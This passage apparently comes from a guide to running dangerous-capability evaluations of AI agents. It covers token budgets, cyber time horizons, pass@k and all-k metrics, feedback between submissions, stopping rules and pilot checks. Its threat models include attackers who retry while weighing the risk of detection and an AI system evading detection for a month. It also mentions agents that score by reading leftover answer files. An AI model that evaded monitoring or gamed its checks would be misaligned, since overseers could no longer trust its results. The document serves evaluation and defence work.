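If a score rises 3 percentage points between 5 million and 10 million tokens, the growth rate g is about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30. Under the rule, remaining growth is weak if g is below 1. This standard is demanding for small samples. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two successes during the last doubling give a growth rate of 1.3, which counts as still rising. With FrontierMath's 12 tasks, a single late success is enough to put the rate above 1. Evaluators who use the rule should report the number of late successes alongside the growth rate.

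The table shows the average gains from raising budgets beyond what evaluators usually allow. Where usual budgets vary, the gains are counted from the highest. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
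| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. Relative to its size, that increase helped almost as much as the one on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, is the clearest case where extra tokens hardly matter, since every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

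AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same research, reports a very different increase for software tasks, about 25%. That increase is measured from 1 million tokens, whereas the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are measured from the highest budgets in common use. The usual limits on TerminalBench correspond to about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, because each task has its own time limit. Most of the improvement between 1 million and 10 million tokens therefore falls within the range that evaluators already use.

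The post's percentages may also be relative increases. On FrontierMath, a rise of 11.7 points to an average of about 63% is a relative increase of 23%, close to the 22% that the post gives for mathematics and academic questions.

A curve can flatten before a model reaches its limit. When models received no feedback on their answers, the rule against repeated answers ended at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, where it ended 66%. Most attempts therefore never used their full budget. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro shows that the models ran out of new answers under this simple scaffold, and a better scaffold might have kept them working productively.

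Cybersecurity tasks benefit more clearly from large budgets. In a study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private tasks with much higher limits than usual, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but took 25 times as many extra tokens.

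Many older models levelled off early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared models task by task on six benchmarks. Newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six, succeeded more consistently on five, and used fewer output tokens per solved task on four. An evaluator who keeps an old budget for consistency may therefore miss much of the progress on the hardest tasks.

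### How a cap changes the time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. AISI uses a rate of 80% for its cyber estimates. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimated horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

The cap has such a large effect because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI identified the fewest tokens any tested agent had needed to solve it. This minimum rose with human working time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task eight times as long needed about four to eight times as many tokens. If an agent needs 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, a cap of 2.5 million prevents it from finishing any task longer than two and a half hours, however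 capable it is. No model finished The Last Ones, a 20-hour cyber range, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The relationship is loose and can change as models improve. According to AISI, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under that cap and the sixth every time without it, so the cap caused its failures on that task.

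A cap can also distort the trend, because it holds back newer models more than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February 2026, AISI estimated with the lower cap that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows about sixfold in a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year.

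The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task AISI reports for the suite would take an expert 12 hours, so the figure is longer than any task the models attempted. AISI also timed human experts on only just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

The research firm Lyptus Research also found that a larger token budget raised a model's measured time horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm gave models 2 million tokens per task and estimated a horizon of about three hours at 50% success. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the research, adds that the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. Rerunning only the failures exaggerates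 the effect, because failed tasks get a second chance while lucky successes still count. A model with a 50% chance on every task would reach 75% this way even with the same budget.

Higher spending per task doesn't necessarily mean models have become less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of rising costs. Compute costs may rise relative to the cost of a person doing the same task, or models may take on longer tasks that would also cost more if people did them. In a later analysis, Redwood Research estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share has not risen.

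A fixed token cap becomes tighter as evaluators add longer tasks. They can avoid this by setting each task's budget in proportion to the time a human needs to complete it, for example 5 million tokens per hour. The rate should come from pilot runs, since the tokens needed per hour vary between fields and models.

### The case for tight limits

Cost is the most obvious reason to set a tight limit, but for many tasks it is a weak one. In the study with Irregular, an AISI run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600. Cost is a stronger reason for much longer tasks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. At $85 per 100 million tokens, ten runs of that length on each of 20 tasks would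 cost $170,000.

A tight limit can also preserve comparisons over time. AISI keeps the cap for its horizon estimates at 2.5 million tokens, although it says this understates what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. That justifies keeping the cap to track the trend, but not using the resulting score to decide whether to release a model.

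A limit can also reproduce a real deadline, such as the time before a security team notices an intruder, but that deadline has to come from the threat model. A cap of 2.5 million tokens doesn't correspond to anything in the infrastructure example, where the inside developer has months.

Finally, a benchmark builder can use time limits to change a task's difficulty without changing its subject. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives agents the same data-science tasks with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. The shortest limit tests whether an agent can quickly produce a basic solution, while the longest leaves time to improve it. *1GC-7RC* (2026) gives agents 40 to 120 minutes to train a model from scratch, so that success depends more on what they already know about machine learning.

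These limits also change which ability the test measures. On one TerminalBench task, Anthropic saw some models start by installing a large set of standard software packages, which used up the memory before they wrote any of the solution. Others wrote the necessary mathematics themselves and needed far less memory. Tight limits favor the second approach, even if both would work on an attacker's own computer. A builder who makes a task harder by tightening the limits should therefore describe the result as performance under those limits.

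### People and agents with the same amount of time

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research tasks, shows that the time limit can reverse a ranking. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems when both had 32. A developer that saw only the two-hour result might have concluded that AI had overtaken its researchers.

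Those agents are now far out of date, but the crossing point remains a useful measure. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more at budgets below it, and people achieve more at budgets above it. Unlike a comparison at 2 or 32 hours, the expenditure horizon does not depend on which budget the evaluator chooses.

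METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It then had agents start from a record set in March 2026. After more than $10,000 of spending, their estimated expenditure horizons were between zero and about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured the results again.

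The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. If an agent quickly achieves a 1% improvement and then stops progressing, its horizon is $2,500 under METR's estimate. If that improvement actually costs people $5,000, the same performance gives a horizon of $5,000. METR expects comparisons between agents to be more reliable than the absolute figures, because an error in the human estimate would affect every agent's horizon.

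The agents also began from a program that people had already improved 78 times, so few easy gains remained. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the results provide little evidence about the best agents of late 2026. If an agent outperforms people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the measure no longer applies. Evaluators can then compare how much the agent and people would each spend to reach the same score.

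### Cost per success

Irregular proposed judging whether an attack would be affordable by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is c/p. An attacker who can keep making independent attempts would spend that much on average to succeed once.

In their tests of difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. It starts high because almost every run fails on a very small budget, and it rises again because evaluators with a very large budget pay for runs that continue long after the model has made a fatal mistake. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success to measure capability without overspending.

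Evaluators can underestimate a model if they choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of runs that cost $0.40 each and in 30% of runs that cost $10 each. Each success costs $8 with the small budget and about $33 with the large one, but an evaluator who used only the small budget would report 5% and miss most of what the model can do. On 100 tasks, the small budget buys 5 successes for $40 and the large one buys 30 for $1,000. The extra 25 successes cost about $38 each, which few serious attackers would find expensive.

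Whether cheap retries get round this depends on how the successes are spread across the tasks. If every task has a 5% chance of success in each cheap run, 25 cheap runs cost $10 and succeed at least once 72% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵), well above the 30% from one expensive run. But if the model always solves the same 5 tasks out of 100 and never the others, more cheap runs add nothing. The cost per success across all tasks is $8 in both cases, so an evaluator should also calculate it for each task, and report "no success observed" for any task the model never solved.

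Total spending can also mislead if the evaluator lets runs continue long after the model stops making progress. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point about METR's time-horizon data, where total spending may be much higher than the cost of reaching the reported performance. The cumulative curve helps because it shows the budget at which performance levelled off.

### Choosing and checking a budget

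An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do should start with the largest budget that they or the threat actor could afford. They run a pilot at that cap, record how many tokens each success took, and plot cumulative successes against tokens used. A few runs with lower caps show whether the model works differently with a smaller budget.

Evaluators should tell the model its budget unless the threat model gives a reason to hide it. In *Agent in a Bottle*, agents can check their remaining time and tokens. Anthropic went further in one version of an attack-writing test with a 300-turn limit, where the scaffold warned the model when the limit was close and prompted it to continue if it stopped early. A second version without these prompts made it possible to see how much they helped.

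The evaluator then has to separate runs that ran out of budget from those that ended with a wrong answer. The following results are invented, for a lateral-movement test in the infrastructure example, where the threshold is success in 10% of attempts:

| Token cap | Succeeded | Wrong answer or gave up | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 4% | 20% | 76% |
| 10 million | 9% | 34% | 57% |
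| 50 million | 16% | 49% | 35% |

An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have placed the model just below the threshold. At 50 million it is above, and the success rate is still rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget. The last column also gives a rough upper bound of 51%, which the success rate would reach if every run that exhausted its budget eventually succeeded and the other runs stayed as they were. If only 1% of runs had exhausted their budget, a larger budget could have added at most one point, and the evaluator would need a better scaffold to get more out of the model.

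A tight limit can also cause wrong answers. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026), a study of agents' memory, counted a run as over budget if the agent searched its memory more than twice. Under a low limit on steps, Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer within the budget in 38.5% of runs and never went over. The researchers then reran the affected queries with a limit of six steps. Wrong answers within the budget fell to 9.6%, and 37.7% of runs went over budget, while the final success rate rose by less than 2 points. The low limit had apparently made the agent answer too early. An evaluator can check for this by reading some of the wrong answers and rerunning a random sample of all tasks with a looser limit.

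If the curve is still rising and many runs have exhausted their budget, the evaluator should raise the cap. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve new tasks. Saving the state of each exhausted run lets the evaluator continue from that point instead of starting again. It also avoids the bias in the Lyptus reruns, because the model gets more time on the same attempt rather than a new attempt that could succeed by luck.

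## Setting the number of attempts and the feedback between them

Evaluators often use the word "attempts" for fresh starts on a task, for answers submitted during a single run, and for extra runs that only measure the success rate more precisely. A fresh start gives the model another chance to succeed by luck, while continuing a run gives it more time.

Suppose an agent runs 50 times on a task and can submit three answers each time. The runs are separate attempts, and the answers are submissions within them. How to interpret the 50 runs depends on how many tries the threat actor would have. If the actor could also try 50 times, the evaluator needs to know whether any run succeeded. If the actor has only one try, the runs are repeats for estimating the probability that it succeeds, and one success in 50 suggests a rate of about 2%.

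### Estimating the chance of at least one success

For an actor who can try k times, the chance of succeeding at least once is pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. An evaluator runs a task n times, counts the successes c, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. With ten runs and two successes, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them leave out both successes. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

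Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts gives results for pass@5 that are too low on average, because underestimating the success rate lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The observed rate of 20% gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, which would be the correct pass@5 if the true rate were exactly 20%. But over many sets of ten runs at that true rate, this method would average 0.59, while the estimator would average 0.67.

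*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate of pass@k requires at least k runs, so five runs cannot provide one for pass@100. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per problem for values of k up to 100. The runs must also be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against counting the software tests applied to a single submission as runs in the pass@k formula. A program that passes eight of ten tests counts as one failed attempt.

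The best settings for the model can also depend on the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right. An evaluator who tunes a model for single attempts may therefore underestimate what an actor with many attempts could achieve.

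### Success at least once and success every time

In some uses, one failure is enough to cause harm. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer service agents and proposed measuring the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. This measure is written pass^k, which is easy to misread as pass@k, and is estimated as C(c, k)/C(n, k) from c successes in n runs. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimated chance of five successes out of five is 56/252, or 22%. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

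Pass@k and all-k success can differ greatly. A model that succeeds in 60% of independent attempts has a 99.99% chance of at least one success in ten (pass@k) and a 0.6% chance of ten successes (all-k). Pass@k is the better guide when an attacker needs to find only one flaw and can discard the failures. All-k success matters more when a company wants an agent to process refunds without supervision, or when a threat model requires an AI system to avoid detection every day for a month. If the actor gets only one chance, the evaluator should report the ordinary success rate.

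### Why an average success rate cannot be extrapolated

If GPT-4o had a 61% chance on every retail task, it would succeed eight times in a row only 2% of the time (0.61⁸). The measured figure was much higher because the model was very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. The same variation affects pass@k. These three hypothetical suites all have an average success rate of 20%:

| Tasks in the suite | One attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
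|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a 20% chance on every task | 20% | 89% | Almost 0% |
| It has a 40% chance on half the tasks and never solves the rest | 20% | 50% | Almost 0% |
| It always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Evaluators who know only the average cannot tell these suites apart, so they should estimate pass@k for each task before averaging.

Long tasks are often too expensive to run as many times as an attacker could. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, propose estimating how success rates vary across the set of tasks and extrapolating from that distribution. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over rates between 0% and 100%, or a mixture of up to four such curves. From five runs per task, they predicted all-60 success and the average of pass@1 to pass@60, then compared the predictions with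 estimates from 80 runs. On three collections of mathematics and science questions, the average error was between 1.4 and 6.6 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 points when they used each task's observed success rate directly.

Tironi and colleagues still recommend the standard estimators when there are at least k runs, and their method assumes that attempts are independent. Another weakness for safety work is that a Beta curve gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so the fitted curve predicts that every task will eventually be solved given enough attempts. Five failures cannot show whether a task is impossible for the AI model or just hard, so extrapolating from five runs to the 2,000 attempts of the state programme described earlier would depend mostly on the shape of the curve.

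### Repeated submissions and feedback

In their study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, they prompted the model to refine it or try a substantially different approach. In half of the runs, the model received oracle feedback, which showed whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other half, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

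The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose between the first submission and the last. HealthBench gives partial credit, so McFadyen and colleagues counted any score above the median as a success.

| Benchmark | Average gain | With oracle feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
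| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 25.2 | 9.3 |

Repeated submission helped on every benchmark, but oracle feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The feedback seems to have helped mainly by keeping the models searching. On those two benchmarks, successful runs with feedback used slightly more submissions than successful runs without it.

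The number of useful submissions also varied across benchmarks. Models achieved 90% of their total gain within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench they needed five with feedback and 14 without it. A limit of four would have made little difference on the first three benchmarks but cut off much of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam.

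The gains without feedback are probably larger than a user would see, because a correct answer counted even if the model later replaced it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

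Oracle feedback is realistic when the user can check the answer independently, for instance by running a program or a formal proof checker. It is much less realistic for expert questions, because someone with the answer key to Humanity's Last Exam would not need the model. For a threat actor with such questions, the 9-point gain is a better guide than the 25-point gain. In laboratory work, the experiment provides the feedback, but it may take days and may not show which step went wrong.

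### One long run or ten shorter ones

An evaluator with a fixed amount of compute can use it for one long run or divide it among several fresh starts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full token cap with ten runs at a tenth of the cap each. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, this meant one run of 5 million tokens or ten of 500,000. They estimated the results of the short runs from the long ones, as they did for their token curves.

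| Benchmark | One long run | At least one success in ten short runs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 |

Splitting the budget helps only if each run still has enough tokens to make progress. Ten runs overtook a single run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, both of which consist of questions that the models answered without tools. On the other three benchmarks, where models have to write code, run it and build on the results, ten runs overtook a single run only at a total of 5 million to 30 million tokens.

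Splitting the budget across several runs tended to help newer models less on all five benchmarks, though with only six models the trends are rough. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models can often notice a mistake and change course during a long run, so they need a fresh start less and lose more when the run is cut short. An evaluator who splits the budget because splitting worked for last year's models may therefore underestimate the latest ones.

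The two largest gains were on medical and expert-level questions, where a user would find it hardest to choose among ten answers. The figures for ten short runs are therefore upper limits on what a user would get from those runs.

Extra attempts also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, and its errors are independent, a model with no correct answers has a 10% chance of at least one apparent success in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this on Humanity's Last Exam by comparing their automatic grader with two stronger models. The grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, far too few to explain the 19-point gain.

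### When many attempts are realistic

Pass@k describes an actor's chances only if the actor can recognise a success and survive the failures. Chen and colleagues measured how much recognition matters, using a model that wrote short programs. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one try each. With 100 tries each, it wrote at least one program that passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead chose one of the 100 programs without running the tests, taking the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the rate was 44.5%. A user who could not test the programs would therefore have gained little from the other 99 tries.

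Surviving failure matters most when somebody is watching. Suppose an attack succeeds in 5% of attempts, and each failure has a 20% chance of ending the campaign, perhaps because a security team notices it. If p is the chance of success per attempt and d the chance that a failure ends the campaign, the chance of eventual success S satisfies

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

The attacker either succeeds immediately or fails, escapes detection and is back at the start. Solving for S gives

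S = p / [p + (1 − p)d] = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.21

The attacker therefore has about a 21% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts the budget would allow. Without the risk of detection, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 99.4% of the time. With the same 5% success rate, other detection risks give these results:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Average number of attempts made | Chance of eventual success |
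|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100% |
| 1% | 17 | 84% |
| 5% | 10 | 51% |
| 20% | 4 | 21% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |

At a detection risk of 20%, pass@5 (23%) is a reasonable approximation and pass@100 is badly misleading. Even at a 1% risk, success is far from certain. The calculation also assumes that defenders learn nothing from failures they do not trace, which favours the attacker. If they fix the weakness after the first alarm, later attempts are less likely to succeed.

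However, many parts of an attack carry no such risk. The inside developer in the infrastructure example could install the same software on a private machine and let the model attack it hundreds of times, with a clear signal whenever the code works. The developer would risk detection only when using the code on the company's network. A builder can reproduce this with two tests. The first allows many attempts and oracle feedback while the model develops the code. The second allows one attempt, or very few, on a network with active defenders.

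In laboratory work, the number of attempts an actor can make depends instead on how long each one takes and how much material it uses. The novices in the large uplift trial could try each task as often as they liked, but every failure took up some of their time.

### Limits on answers and whether the model knows them

Repeated submissions make guessing more likely to succeed. On a question with four options, a model that tries a different one each time has a 50% chance of finding the right answer in two submissions and is certain to find it in four. It needs no feedback to do this if the grader accepts any correct submission. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

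If a question has M equally plausible answers and the model can submit s different ones, its chance of guessing correctly is s/M. A three-digit code has 1,000 possible values, so a limit of 999 submissions would give almost no protection. To keep the chance below 1% with three submissions, a question needs more than 300 plausible answers. The hidden text in a capture-the-flag task is usually long enough to make guessing hopeless, so the builder can allow unlimited submissions. On questions with few possible answers, the builder can allow only one submission or score only the last one.

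Some real situations also limit the number of attempts, as when a system locks an account after five wrong passwords. Such a limit belongs in the task, as a real deadline does, even if guessing is not otherwise a problem.

Telling a model how many attempts it has can affect how it works, because a model told it has many may submit a rough draft and wait for the response instead of checking its answer first. The prompts that McFadyen and colleagues quote do not mention the cap of 999. If the models worked as though they could resubmit, some of their first answers may have been less careful than under a one-answer rule, which would exaggerate the gains from resubmission. Separate runs in which the prompt announces a limit of one submission would measure any such exaggeration.

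As with a token budget, the model should normally know how many answers it can submit, unless the threat actor would not know the equivalent limit. An attacker can usually find out how many password attempts a login page allows, so hiding that limit would make the model look reckless for reasons unrelated to its ability. A hidden limit is realistic for something the attacker may not know, such as how many suspicious connections will trigger an alarm.

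### How many repeats an evaluation needs

A few failures say very little about whether a model can do something. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with no successes at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still compatible |
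|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

In the infrastructure example, where the threshold is success in 10% of attempts, an evaluator would need 29 runs without a success to conclude that the model is below the threshold. A 1% threshold would require 299. When there are many runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper bound on the success rate.

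Evaluators need many more runs to tell which side of the threshold a success rate is on when the two are close. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 percentage points, and narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 860. Evaluators can save money by starting with a few runs and adding more only if the result is close enough to the threshold that more runs could change the decision.

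Some evaluators require more than one success to count a task as solved. McFadyen and colleagues required two successes in five attempts when they compared which tasks each model could do, so that one lucky attempt would not count. This rule suits a comparison of what models can do fairly reliably, but it would usually miss a rare dangerous success. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least twice in five attempts only 8% of the time.

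Repeats also cannot make up for having too few tasks. With 30 competition mathematics problems and five runs of each, the 95% intervals that Tironi and colleagues calculated were 25 to 30 points wide. Suppose a model's success rates on different tasks average 50% and have a standard deviation of 30 points. The interval for its average on tasks of that kind would then have these approximate widths:

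| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 25 points |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 22 points |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 13 points |

Running the same tasks ten times as often barely narrows the confidence interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite. Using four times as many tasks halves the interval. But if the question is whether the model can do one particular task, such as breaking into a replica of a specific network, only repeated runs of that task reduce the uncertainty.

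### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators usually fix the number of repeats in advance, so they may keep running tasks whose results are already clear while others remain uncertain. AISI's open-source tool optstop adjusts the number as the results come in. For each task and each group of tasks, it calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true success rate given the data and the statistical model's assumptions (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). It uses the results from all the tasks in a group to improve the estimate for the group.

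Sampling stops when the interval is narrow enough, which by default means a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. It can also stop when more data no longer narrows the interval much. If neither happens, the evaluation continues to its planned end. The tasks must come in random order, because a run that began with all the easy ones could stop with too high a score.

A string of failures can make a low success rate look more certain than it is. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so it collects more data before stopping.

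Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, covering three types of score, each at low, medium and high performance. Each evaluation had about 200 tasks and ten runs per task. All the planned runs took place, and the tool recorded when it would have stopped. It would have cut between 57% and 97% of the runs, and between 59% and 84% where the score was pass or fail. Scores from the shortened evaluations differed from the full ones by an average of 0.6 percentage points and at most 2.2.

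These savings come from evaluations with many cheap runs. An evaluator who can afford only five runs of a cyber range has far fewer runs to cut. The nine settings also did not test the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch examined separately, because none had a success rate below 1%. The intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations of pass-or-fail tests, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

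Stopping once the average is precise enough can also leave individual tasks untested. In the three settings with continuous scores, the tool would have stopped after 54 to 142 runs, skipping at least 58 of the 200 tasks. That is acceptable for estimating an average, but a suite of dangerous capabilities may contain one task that matters more than all the others. Pilditch recommends separate groups for factors that may affect performance. For a safety evaluation, the builder should put each critical capability in its own group and set a minimum number of runs for every important task.

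AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests introducing the tool gradually, first applying it to finished evaluations, then having it record its decisions during a full run, and only then allowing it to stop runs. Simpler rules need the same caution. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to a feature of its evaluation software Inspect, gives the example of skipping a task's remaining repeats once the model has failed it several times. With a threshold of 10%, five failures are far too few to justify skipping the rest, and the evaluator should continue until the first success or the 29th failure.

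## Testing the evaluation before its results are used

An agent may succeed on every attempt because it can read the answer in a file the builder forgot to remove. Builders check for such faults with a pilot, a trial run done before anyone relies on the scores.

Irregular advises builders to have a known solution to every task, to be confident that no easier one exists and to confirm that a model can solve it. A pilot can check all of this in five steps:

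1. Skilled people who did not write the task solve it from the instructions. This shows whether it is possible and how long it takes.
2. Models of different strength attempt it. If a weak model succeeds where strong ones fail, or every model stops at the same point, the task may be faulty.
3. The builder reads the transcripts, the records of what each model did, for successes as well as failures.
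4. A tester tries to get the points without doing the work, for example by searching the files for the answer.
5. The models repeat the task with changed details.

The first step reveals faults even in carefully reviewed tasks. Consultants, investment bankers and lawyers with an average of 13 years' experience wrote and reviewed the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work. Experts who had not written or reviewed any of the tasks then worked through 96 of them from scratch, and 10% of those needed a minor correction.

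The second step has to include the strongest models available. Early agents on CORE-Bench often got stuck on incompatible software versions, so a pilot with those agents alone would have missed many of the faults that Nadgir and colleagues later found.

### Timing people

Many evaluation builders measure difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person, which puts very different tasks on one scale. Asking experts to estimate the time is cheaper than measuring it, but less accurate. For the 96 tasks in the *APEX-Agents* pilot, experts estimated an average of 1.70 hours, while the measured average was 1.37 hours. AISI relies on estimates for most of its cyber tasks. It has timed only a few people on the six longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the latest models.

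METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed the people who succeeded at each task, recorded how often AI agents succeeded, and fitted a curve to the results. On the longer software and research tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that it left failed attempts out of the time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting those attempts would have made the tasks look longer. Suppose three people finish in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two others have to stop after 8 hours without finishing. The successful times average 3 hours, but the median for all five people is 4.

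*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* makes a related criticism, that the average leaves out slow attempts. Participants had an incentive to drop tasks when they were making no progress, and most of them effectively had to stop after eight hours.

METR thinks different conventions for human times could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. It averages the times of successful attempts with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow people, and the ordinary mean would be about 25% higher. These effects are small next to the statistical uncertainty. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

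Human results can matter far more when evaluators compare success rates. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, compares models' success rates with those of METR's participants to find the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than people. For Claude Opus 4.5, that length was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, it would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. METR gives these human success rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

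Some recent benchmarks use pay and preparation to get better work from people. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), which times people on office tasks, ties incentives to quality. If an expert rejects a participant's first version, the participant scores zero for the task and must correct the work, and the extra time counts towards their recorded time. When the slower of two people takes more than 1.3 times as long as the faster, a third person does the task too.

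*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, recruited 24 specialists and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two specialists attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. This baseline is hard to beat, because an AI as good as each of two experts would lose to the better of their two attempts two times out of three.

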